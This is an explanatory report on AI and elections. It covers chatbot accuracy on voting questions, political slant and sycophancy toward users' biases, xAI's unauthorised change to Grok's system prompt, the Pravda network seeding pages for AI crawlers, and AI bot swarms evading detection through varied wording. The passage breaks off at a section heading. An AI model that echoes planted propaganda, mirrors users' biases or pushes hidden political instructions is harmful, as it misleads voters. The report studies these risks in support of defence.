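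Campaigns may still find the chatbots useful even if they persuade almost nobody, because campaigns can learn from each reply what a voter cares about. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos gives its clients detailed information on voters' most common questions and frustrations. Campaigns can use this information in speeches and television ads, which reach the 99 in 100 people who never texted back.

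## What happens when voters ask chatbots about the election?

Voters who ask a chatbot whom to support or how to register raise the subject themselves, whereas Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up. A chatbot's answers can also affect the election result without persuading anyone, since a candidate can lose a loyal supporter's vote if the chatbot gives the wrong deadline.

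### How many voters ask?

In October 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue or planned to, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% were using chatbots to find information about the elections that month. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and people may count more than chatbots as AI.

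Neither figure has an obvious counterpart from 2024. Early that year, Pew Research Center asked about trust instead, and about four in ten adults did not trust ChatGPT's information about the election (*Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up*, 2024). The best available comparison is the use of chatbots for any purpose, which rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). In October 2026, 15% of chatbot users asked about the election. The same share of users in 2024 would have been about 5% of adults. The real figure was probably lower, because Google had set its chatbot Gemini to turn away most election questions that year. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were all becoming more open to questions about the midterms (Nix, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, 2026).

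*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these chatbot users looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. Each of these 40% groups is about 3% of all adults.

Many more people read AI-written answers without going to a chatbot. About 60% of Americans say they read the AI summaries that search engines show above their results, according to a survey cited in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. Someone who searches for "polling hours Ohio" may get an AI answer without choosing to, and would probably not mention it to a pollster.

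### Wrong dates and missing steps

In early 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five AI models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the models correctly answered that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls. The group rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to PBS. That August, five states' chief election officials wrote to Elon Musk because Grok had wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. Biden had just withdrawn, so the error implied that Harris could not replace him on those ballots. X then began sending people with election questions to an official government site.

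Several groups tested newer chatbots in 2026. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure includes correct answers that cited a poor source. De la Fuente and colleagues put voters' questions to six models in June, and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services up to the midterm election. In late October, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

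| Test | What the testers rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, early 2024 | Five models' answers to 26 questions | More than half inaccurate |
| Forum AI, May 2026, in Bloomberg Government | Four chatbots' answers about elections | Nearly 36% with a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models' answers to 900 voter questions in English | 12% wrong or outdated, another 16% incomplete |
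| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | Seven services' answers on voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |

The tests used different questions and standards, so the table cannot show how fast accuracy improved. Proof News' group asked basic questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place, while ISD chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. But the chatbots have very probably become more accurate since 2024, partly because they can now look up current rules on the web.

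*Innovating for the Public Good* took its questions word for word from Google's suggested searches. People do search for these, though they may ask a chatbot longer questions and follow up. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that Claude's web version gave similar results. ISD also found Claude less reliable than ChatGPT (64% of answers accurate and complete, compared with 89%), but it too used the developer interface, so its result doesn't settle whether the interface affected Claude's answers.

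Meta's model twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late, and a fifth of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek relied on information from past election cycles. All six models did worse in Spanish than in English, with 55% of Spanish answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

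The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of the answers on voting logistics could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If 3% of adults each asked one such question, about one adult in 500, or around half a million people, would have received a misleading answer. Far fewer will have lost their vote, since many already knew the rules or checked them elsewhere.

Errors like these also affect both parties and largely cancel out, unless one party's voters ask chatbots more often. There is some sign that Democratic voters do. In a May poll, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 21% of voters under 35 expected to ask chatbots for information, compared with 8% of those over 65, and that voters of colour were much more likely to do so than white voters. Younger voters and voters of colour have tended to favour Democrats, so careless answers may hurt the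 party slightly more.

### How an answer comes to lean

A chatbot's answers can favour one side even when nobody has told it to persuade.

One cause of political slant in chatbots' answers is the text the models learn from. Training adjusts a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, so if most articles in that collection describe a policy in one party's vocabulary, the model will tend to use that vocabulary too. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and any political preferences the raters share can carry over.

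A company can also shape answers through the system prompt, instructions that users normally do not see and that the company places before every conversation. Changing the prompt takes minutes and affects all users at once, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive.

Finally, many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, which depend on how the question is worded. When Innovating for the Public Good asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. A voter who asks about an accusation will therefore get an answer based on different sources than one who asks who the candidate is. The nonprofit did not run the same test with attacks on Republicans.

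Users can influence the answers chatbots give them about the election. From July to November 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily. Their paper, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), describes models' tendency to defer to users' preferences as a known problem. Fortune (2025) reported that the answers were sensitive to steering, such as telling the model something about the person asking. David Rand, who ran the persuasion experiments with Harris and Trump chatbots, warned The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models can mirror their users' biases. He had still used one before a school board election, uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking which candidate matched him best.

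### Measuring the lean

Researchers have no agreed neutral answer to compare a chatbot's answer with, so they use substitutes. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

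Another method is to make the same request from both sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and one against, and compare the effort and quality of the responses. Anthropic used about 1,350 such pairs in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), with an AI model as the judge. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. Anthropic designed the test and its own model did well on it, but it also published higher scores for two competitors.

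Forum AI's testers rated chatbots' answers to questions about the news. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were biased, they leaned left, and Grok mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

These findings are compatible, because Grok can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when someone asks an open question. Open questions are closer to what voters ask, so Anthropic's method probably understates the lean they encounter. Public ratings have a different weakness, because people may see an accurate answer as slanted if the facts embarrass their party.

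Any such measurement also goes out of date. The MIT team found that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted during the 2024 campaign. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study of voting information, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election searches in private browsing mode and gave only links. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous testing partly for this reason.

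### The change to Grok's instructions

The "white genocide" episode of May 2025 shows how one person inside a company can change what a chatbot tells millions of people. xAI, the company that makes Grok, said that someone had altered the chatbot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the answers around the clock.

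Two months later Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Publishing prompts therefore helps outsiders only if the published version is complete and current.

Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok raised South Africa in replies about baseball. An instruction to describe one Senate candidate slightly more warmly, applied only to questions about that race, would be much harder to notice, as the hidden instructions in Velez and colleagues' experiment were. Researchers who ask a chatbot the same questions every day could detect a sudden shift in its answers, but they would struggle to tell a deliberate change from an ordinary model update.

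### The Pravda network

Outsiders can try to influence a chatbot's answers by publishing pages for it to find. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, and the group suspected that they were aimed at the software that collects text for AI models.

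In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. It put 15 of these claims to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers and corrected it in 48%. They cited Pravda sites in 56 answers.

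Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. Of 416 answers they collected from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attribute the few failures to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly propaganda. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits from alarm about the problem, and two thirds of its prompts were loaded. Its figure better reflects what a determined propagandist can get from a chatbot than what an ordinary voter would see.

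The data void explanation suggests that planted pages have little chance of dominating searches about presidential nominees, whom reliable outlets cover heavily. They could much more easily dominate searches about a candidate for county clerk or a rumour that starts on election morning. ISD found that government sites supplied most of the sources for ordinary voting questions, and it advises officials to keep those pages current and open to the software that collects text for chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki, who study attempts to corrupt AI answers, also want election offices and AI companies to coordinate more closely.

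Campaigns, like the Pravda network, have an incentive to get chatbots to quote them, and most of the ways they can do so are legitimate. Across the nonprofit's test, campaign websites supplied 4.6% of citations, slightly less than social media. In October the services cited social media less, and campaign sites received about two and a half times as many citations as social media did. Campaigns may gain more from writing clear web pages for chatbots to quote than from posting on X, which none of ISD's six models cited.

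### What would voters have read instead?

Whether chatbots harm voters depends on how accurate they are compared with the sources voters would otherwise use, such as a search engine, a relative or a Facebook post. Chatbots may well be better than these sources on well-known false claims. ISD asked six models leading questions about non-citizen voting, rigged machines and similar stories. The models usually refuted the claims, and none endorsed them in more than 4% of answers, though Meta's was ambiguous in 22% and Gemini in 18%. Each test was a single question, and a user who keeps pushing might get a different response.

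Corrections from AI can also have lasting effects. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written warnings about election rumours, given either as an article or as a conversation with a chatbot. Both reduced belief in the rumours, and the reduction persisted when the researchers contacted participants again. The articles worked about as well as the chatbots, so a newspaper or election office could achieve the same effect by publishing an article, provided that people read it. Chatbots have the advantage that some people already use them to check claims. In Pew's survey, 71% of election users did so, which amounts to nearly 6% of all adults.

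For practical questions about voting, a state's election website remains the safer source. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google gave more accurate answers than before but directed voters to that website less than half the time. OpenAI has since tried to improve ChatGPT's voting information. By 20 October 2026 it had connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

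Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned study of VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that answers voters' questions about their own ballot from verified sources. The researchers plan to give voters VoteMate and compare it with the other tools voters use to learn about elections. They also plan to test it against the leading commercial models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer.

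## What could fleets of AI-run accounts do that older botnets could not?

Unlike a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate, someone reading the replies under a local news story doesn't know who or what wrote them, and may assume that a dozen accounts with the same opinion belong to neighbours. Political operators have created that impression for years with fake accounts, run either by hand or as botnets, which are groups of automated accounts under one operator. Warnings about 2028 depend on the claim that AI removes the weaknesses that made those operations ineffective. The Russian campaign of 2016 shows what those weaknesses were.

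### What the 2016 Twitter campaign achieved

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. A polling company interviewed the respondents several times between April and late October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from accounts the respondents followed, covering the eight months before election day, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

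About 63% of the users had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which would be 32 million Americans, but 1% of users received 70% of the posts and 10% received 98%. Most of the posts appeared because an ordinary account that the user followed had reposted them.

In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If Russian posts were as concentrated among a few users that month as over the whole campaign, nine in ten users received about one every 11 days. People who called themselves strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

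Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's opinions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. For almost all the opinion measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They could not rule out a smaller effect, such as the 0.034 found in the eight-week chatbot experiment.

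The best estimate of the effect on votes was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with plausible values ranging from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. About a fifth of adults used Twitter, so even if a net 0.78% of its users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin among all voters would have moved by only about 0.3 points, counting each switch twice. That is less than the 0.77 points by which Clinton lost Wisconsin, which she would have needed to win along with Michigan and Pennsylvania.

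The study was observational, so people who received many of the posts may have differed from other users in ways that the repeated interviews did not capture. A post in a user's feed was only a potential exposure, because the user may have scrolled past it or not logged in that day. The researchers relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts and could not check how the company had compiled it. They did not examine Facebook or the hacking that accompanied the campaign. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election result.

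Most important for 2028, the estimates depend on the small group of people who received most of the posts. Eady and colleagues warn that the result could have been different if the posts had reached other people, and a more capable operation would try to reach them.

### The argument about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues defined a malicious AI swarm by five properties in *Science* in January 2026. Its AI-controlled accounts keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

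The *Science* paper lists five advances that could make this possible. One operator could direct thousands of fake personas, which would adapt to local conditions and synchronise only occasionally. The software could map social networks, find receptive communities and address each in its own style of language, whereas the Russian posts of 2016 mostly reached people who already agreed. Varied language, realistic faces and irregular posting times would make the accounts harder to detect. The accounts could test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. Because they can run indefinitely, they could also stay in a community for years and slowly change its norms.

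Schroeder and colleagues see false consensus as the main route to harm. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which makes sense when those others formed their opinions independently. Ten parents who each complain about a school are better evidence than one parent who complains ten times. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the reader mistakes one opinion for ten. This differs from a chatbot winning someone over in conversation, because no single post has to be false or especially persuasive.

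Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that their paper combines findings with forecasts. They can cite evidence for the result of the 2016 campaign, for AI-written falsehoods that readers rated as more human-like than those written by people, for changes of belief in laboratory conversations, and for deepfakes in several countries' 2024 campaigns. The thousands of cooperating personas, the millions of tests and the gradual change in a community's norms are projections. They call the routes to harm "conditional claims", which are more likely to come true where platforms reward coordinated messages and give little weight to where posts come from.

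Some of the evidence for false consensus comes from simulations. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), researchers gave language models realistic user profiles and had them discuss political subjects. Adding 80 AI agents who argued against the prevailing side raised the share of opposition by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism. A language model playing a voter may be much easier to sway than a real voter with social ties and long-held opinions, so these results show that the mechanism is plausible but are weak evidence of the size of the effect on real voters.

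The Guardian's *Experts warn of threat to democracy from 'AI bot swarms'* reported that such swarms could be deployed at scale to disrupt the 2028 presidential election. Jonas Kunst declined to predict outcomes and told UBC only that "the capability curve is clear". His claim is easier to defend, since costs have already fallen and nobody has yet shown a swarm changing an election.

### Looking for accounts that are too alike

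Platforms and researchers usually find coordinated accounts by looking for similarities that would be unlikely if the accounts were independent. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) gives identical patterns of reposting and synchronised posts as examples. If two strangers each reposted 10 of a day's 1,000 political posts at random, they would have 0.1 posts in common on average, so an overlap of eight would be very suspicious.

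Real supporters of the same candidate follow the same politicians and share the same clips, and a campaign may ask thousands of volunteers to post at the same hour. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordination often has nothing to do with manipulation. Investigators therefore have to ask how much similarity is normal for the group they are studying, and they combine several signals.

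AI weakens the simplest sign of coordination, repeated text. A person who runs 300 accounts by hand will copy and paste, but a language model can make the same point in 300 different ways at almost no cost. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation of discussions on the messaging app Telegram for testing detectors, says that such surface signals are now easy to avoid. Investigators can compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, but this is more likely to flag genuine supporters, because people who sincerely agree also write posts with the same meaning.

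False alarms are as much of a problem in detecting swarms as in counting AI images. Suppose a million accounts post about an election, and 1,000 of them belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 90% of the swarm and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will flag 900 fake accounts and almost 10,000 real ones. A platform that suspended them all during a campaign would silence about 11 real users for every fake account it removed.

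Another approach is to recognise the AI's writing. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, people do this only slightly better than chance, and automated detectors are unreliable on short posts. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) also reports that older detectors, which relied mainly on account details and networks, fail against sophisticated AI bots. But its new models identified such bots from their content with high accuracy, even on real posts unlike those in the training data. If this holds up, AI text will be easier to detect than Schroeder and colleagues fear. Such a detector still cannot distinguish a swarm from the growing number of voters who use chatbots to polish their own posts.

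Varied wording does not hide every sign of coordination, because the accounts still have a common purpose. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for Africa, suggests looking for groups of accounts that simultaneously change how they frame a subject. The accounts may need little central direction to do this. In the simulations of *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents that had only minimal information about their peers coordinated almost as strongly as agents that discussed strategy together. An investigator might therefore find no record of orders but could still measure the coordination.

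### The accounts that investigators have found

In January 2026 The New York Times began tracking TikTok accounts on which AI-generated men and women praised Trump. It found at least 304 of them, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), which republished the investigation. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. Neither The Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network.

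Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers and some posts had more than 500,000 views, though bots may have inflated these figures and nobody knows how many of the viewers were American voters. Comments suggested that many users thought the avatars were real people. Trump reposted at least one of them, a blonde who made unfounded claims about California's governor. She had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one by the next day.

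A co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to make. The Times followed one account that posted 37 videos. If all 304 accounts had posted as often, their videos would have cost between about $11,000 and $34,000 in total, less than campaigns often spend to air a single television ad.

The accounts match the definition of a swarm only in part:

| Property of a swarm | What the investigation found |
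|---|---|
| Lasting identities | Weak: one account changed its avatar's appearance six times in 37 videos |
| Shared goal with varied content | A shared message, but clusters of accounts used identical captions and images |
| Adaptation to responses | Unclear: the changes in appearance may have been attempts to suit different audiences |
| Little human supervision | Unknown, because nobody identified the operators |
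| Several platforms | Similar accounts on four platforms, but no proof of a common operator |

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* recommends measuring each property as a matter of degree. By that standard, the TikTok network was closer to an older botnet. Its operators used AI to make people who looked real, but gave several of them the same ungrammatical caption about loving God, America and Trump. The repeated caption allowed the Times to link the accounts, and a more careful operator might have escaped notice. Known networks are therefore probably less sophisticated than any that investigators have missed.

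TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, said it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and began removing them. It concluded that spammers were using politics to attract engagement. That may well be true, since an avatar that gains followers by praising Trump can later advertise vitamins to them. But whatever the motive, viewers who saw one cheerful Trump supporter after another would have gotten the same impression of his popularity.

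Foreign operators have also used AI video to make a campaign look like a popular movement. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) traced a protest campaign to a network that had earlier promoted closer ties with Russia. One of the network's leading accounts posted AI-generated scenes contrasting a prosperous Soviet Union with a bleak present-day Moldova.

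OpenAI can see a different part of these operations because some of the people who run them use ChatGPT. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two. The Russian one, aimed at Latin America, ran a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. After a Polish news site wrote about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested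 barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found, and AI-run accounts had little to do with it. The operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are a poor measure of their success.

The Iranian operation resembled a fleet of accounts more closely. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the articles' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish,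 and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such language a few years ago.

In both operations, planting stories in established outlets seems to have reached more people than posting from fake accounts. OpenAI said the operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

### Can a swarm find an audience?

In 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made the main objection to the warnings. He told KQED that AI helps operators produce more content and translate it better, but does not solve their main problem, distribution. New accounts have no followers, so even 10,000 of them can easily end up talking only to one another. The Iranian comments of 2026 fit his argument.

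The TikTok avatars are a partial answer, since nearly all the accounts had posted their first visible video within the past year and some reached hundreds of thousands of views. The Russian accounts of 2016 also got most of their exposure from ordinary users' reposts, so an operator does not need a large following if a few people with real followers share a post. Success was rare, however, with 1% of the Russian accounts producing 89% of the Russian posts that appeared in users' feeds. Low costs help because an operator who can afford ten times as many attempts can expect more successes, at least until the accounts compete with each other.

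Another obstacle is the amount of other material that people see. If Russian fake accounts had put ten times as many posts into users' feeds in 2016, distributed in the same way, nine users in ten would still have received only about one a day, compared with about 140 from news media and politicians. That is too few for anyone to mistake the fake accounts for a majority. A swarm that wanted to make a presidential candidate look more popular across the country would have to compete with tens of millions of real people who post about the election.

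A fleet would need far fewer accounts in a small community. If 40 people regularly comment in a county's Facebook group, 20 invented residents would make up a third of the voices, and members might see them every day. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this kind of infiltration could let swarms succeed where the Russians failed. The same 20 accounts would make almost no difference in a discussion with 20,000 participants. Local races and disputes within particular groups therefore seem more exposed than the national contest, although a presidential campaign could care a great deal about a few communities in a closely divided state.

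Opponents could also run swarms, and some of the effects would cancel out. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest groups could win such a contest, because platforms often reward outrage and honest groups will not impersonate people. Their argument does not apply to two unscrupulous campaigns, whose invented supporters could offset each other while making the discussion less informative.

Platforms could stop many swarms by requiring proof of personhood, which is evidence that a real and unique person is behind each account. An operator can invent fake people for very little money but cannot easily produce a passport for each one. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising defences, but millions of people have no identity documents, and biometric checks create privacy risks. Criminals can hijack verified accounts, and whistleblowers and dissidents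 may need anonymity to speak safely. The researchers suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post anonymously, with repeated checks and perhaps a token fee.

Platforms also have mixed incentives to introduce such checks. Fake accounts raise the activity figures that help sell advertising, but too many could drive real users away. Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to aim for a tolerable number of fake accounts, which may still be enough to mislead a small group.

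Users may protect themselves by trusting strangers less. Someone who assumes half of all commenters are bots will not take many agreeing comments as proof of public opinion. But that person will also dismiss a genuine protest, and its opponents can encourage this by calling its supporters bots. According to the paper, some operators may even want investigators to expose them, since the discovery spreads doubt. Eady and colleagues suspected that the 2016 campaign had its largest effect this way.

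### What outside researchers cannot see

The Times could see the avatars' faces, captions and follower counts. TikTok could presumably also see where users had logged in and which accounts shared devices. It based its conclusion about spammers on a review that outsiders cannot repeat. Researchers can find the same caption on 50 accounts without knowing whether one person runs them all or 50 people copied a popular template.

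An AI company can see its own customers' requests, as OpenAI did with the Russian reports, but it can't see what someone does with an open model they download and run on a private computer. Linvill told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped get the Russian operators caught. A careful operator would have little reason to repeat the mistake, so a drop in the number of operations AI companies report would be hard to interpret.

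The effect is even harder to measure. Platforms have data on how often each user has seen posts from a suspicious network but rarely publish it, and independent researchers have lost much of the access they had in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag accounts for coordinated behaviour, and to give researchers access that protects users' privacy. Repeating the 2016 study in 2028 would require the contents of voters' feeds and a reliable list of fake accounts, because any fake account the platform missed would be counted as an ordinary voter.

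## Do recommender systems shift political views?

The company that owns a platform sets the rules for which posts its recommender system spreads and can change them for every user at once, while people who run fake accounts have to guess which posts will spread. In 2024, researchers had little evidence on whether the company's choices change people's political views. They have since published two experiments with real users of X and several audits of what X and TikTok recommended during the campaign.

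### How ranking works

When someone opens X, the software collects candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers, whom it finds through networks of follows and reactions. A neural network then predicts how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, or react in other ways. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects how much the company values that kind of reaction, then adds up the results to score the post. After some filtering, the posts with the highest scores appear at the top.

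Twitter (now X) published part of its code in 2023. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) describes a scoring network with about 48 million parameters that used thousands of facts about each post and reader. It also reports that posts from accounts the user did not follow rose from 37% of the main feed in 2023 to about half in 2024. As that share grows, the feed depends more on the company's choices.

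In this invented example, a system has three candidate posts for one user. A like always counts as 1 point, and the company raises the value of a reply from 1 point to 5.

| Candidate post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score when a reply counts 1 | Score when a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 22 | 30 |
| A local newspaper's report on the school budget | 10% | 1% | 11 | 15 |
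| A post calling the other party's voters traitors | 4% | 6% | 10 | 34 |

The insult moves from last place to first. A user who reads only two posts now sees the insult and the photo instead of the photo and the budget report. The formula includes nothing about politics, and the engineer who changed it may only have noticed that people who reply stay longer. A company can also favour particular accounts directly. If it tripled the newspaper's score under the original weights, the budget report would rank first with a score of 33.

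Researchers usually compare recommender systems with a chronological feed, which shows posts only from accounts the user follows, newest first. That feed is also biased, because accounts that post constantly take up more of it.

### Switching ranking off and on

During the 2020 campaign, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Those users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. On its own, this result suggests that ranking has little effect on people's political views.

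Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that the test had come too late, because turning ranking off might not reverse any changes it had already made to people's views or the accounts they followed. They therefore tested turning ranking both on and off, using X, which in 2023 let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Without needing X's permission, they recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 had used the ranked one, which was the default.

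Turning on X's ranked feed made people's opinions more conservative. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 4.7 points more likely to choose issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. That is a third of the shift after one open conversation about basic income in Velez and colleagues' chatbot experiment, but participants in that experiment answered straight after an argument about an unfamiliar subject, whereas the people in the feed experiment had only been using X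 as usual.

Neither party loyalty nor people's feelings about the two parties changed. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Switching ranking off had no effect on any of these opinions. This was the larger group, so the lack of effect is probably not because there were too few participants.

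Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts were about a third of both. The difference was larger for news organisations, whose posts made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up a larger share of the ranked feed.

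People then began to follow accounts the ranked feed had shown them. Those who had switched ranking on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, and conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Those accounts would still be in their feeds if they switched ranking off again. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why switching ranking off had no effect on political views, both in their experiment and in the one with Meta.

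The explanation is plausible but unproven, because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. In this sample they were older and better educated, and used X more often and more for news. The results held after adjustment for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for a trait like wanting to control one's own feed, which might also affect how someone responds to new material. For most of the sample, they also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

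If the explanation is right, most of X's users have already experienced any effect of switching to ranking. A further shift by 2028 would have to come from new users or from a change in what the ranking promotes.

### Moving only the hostile posts

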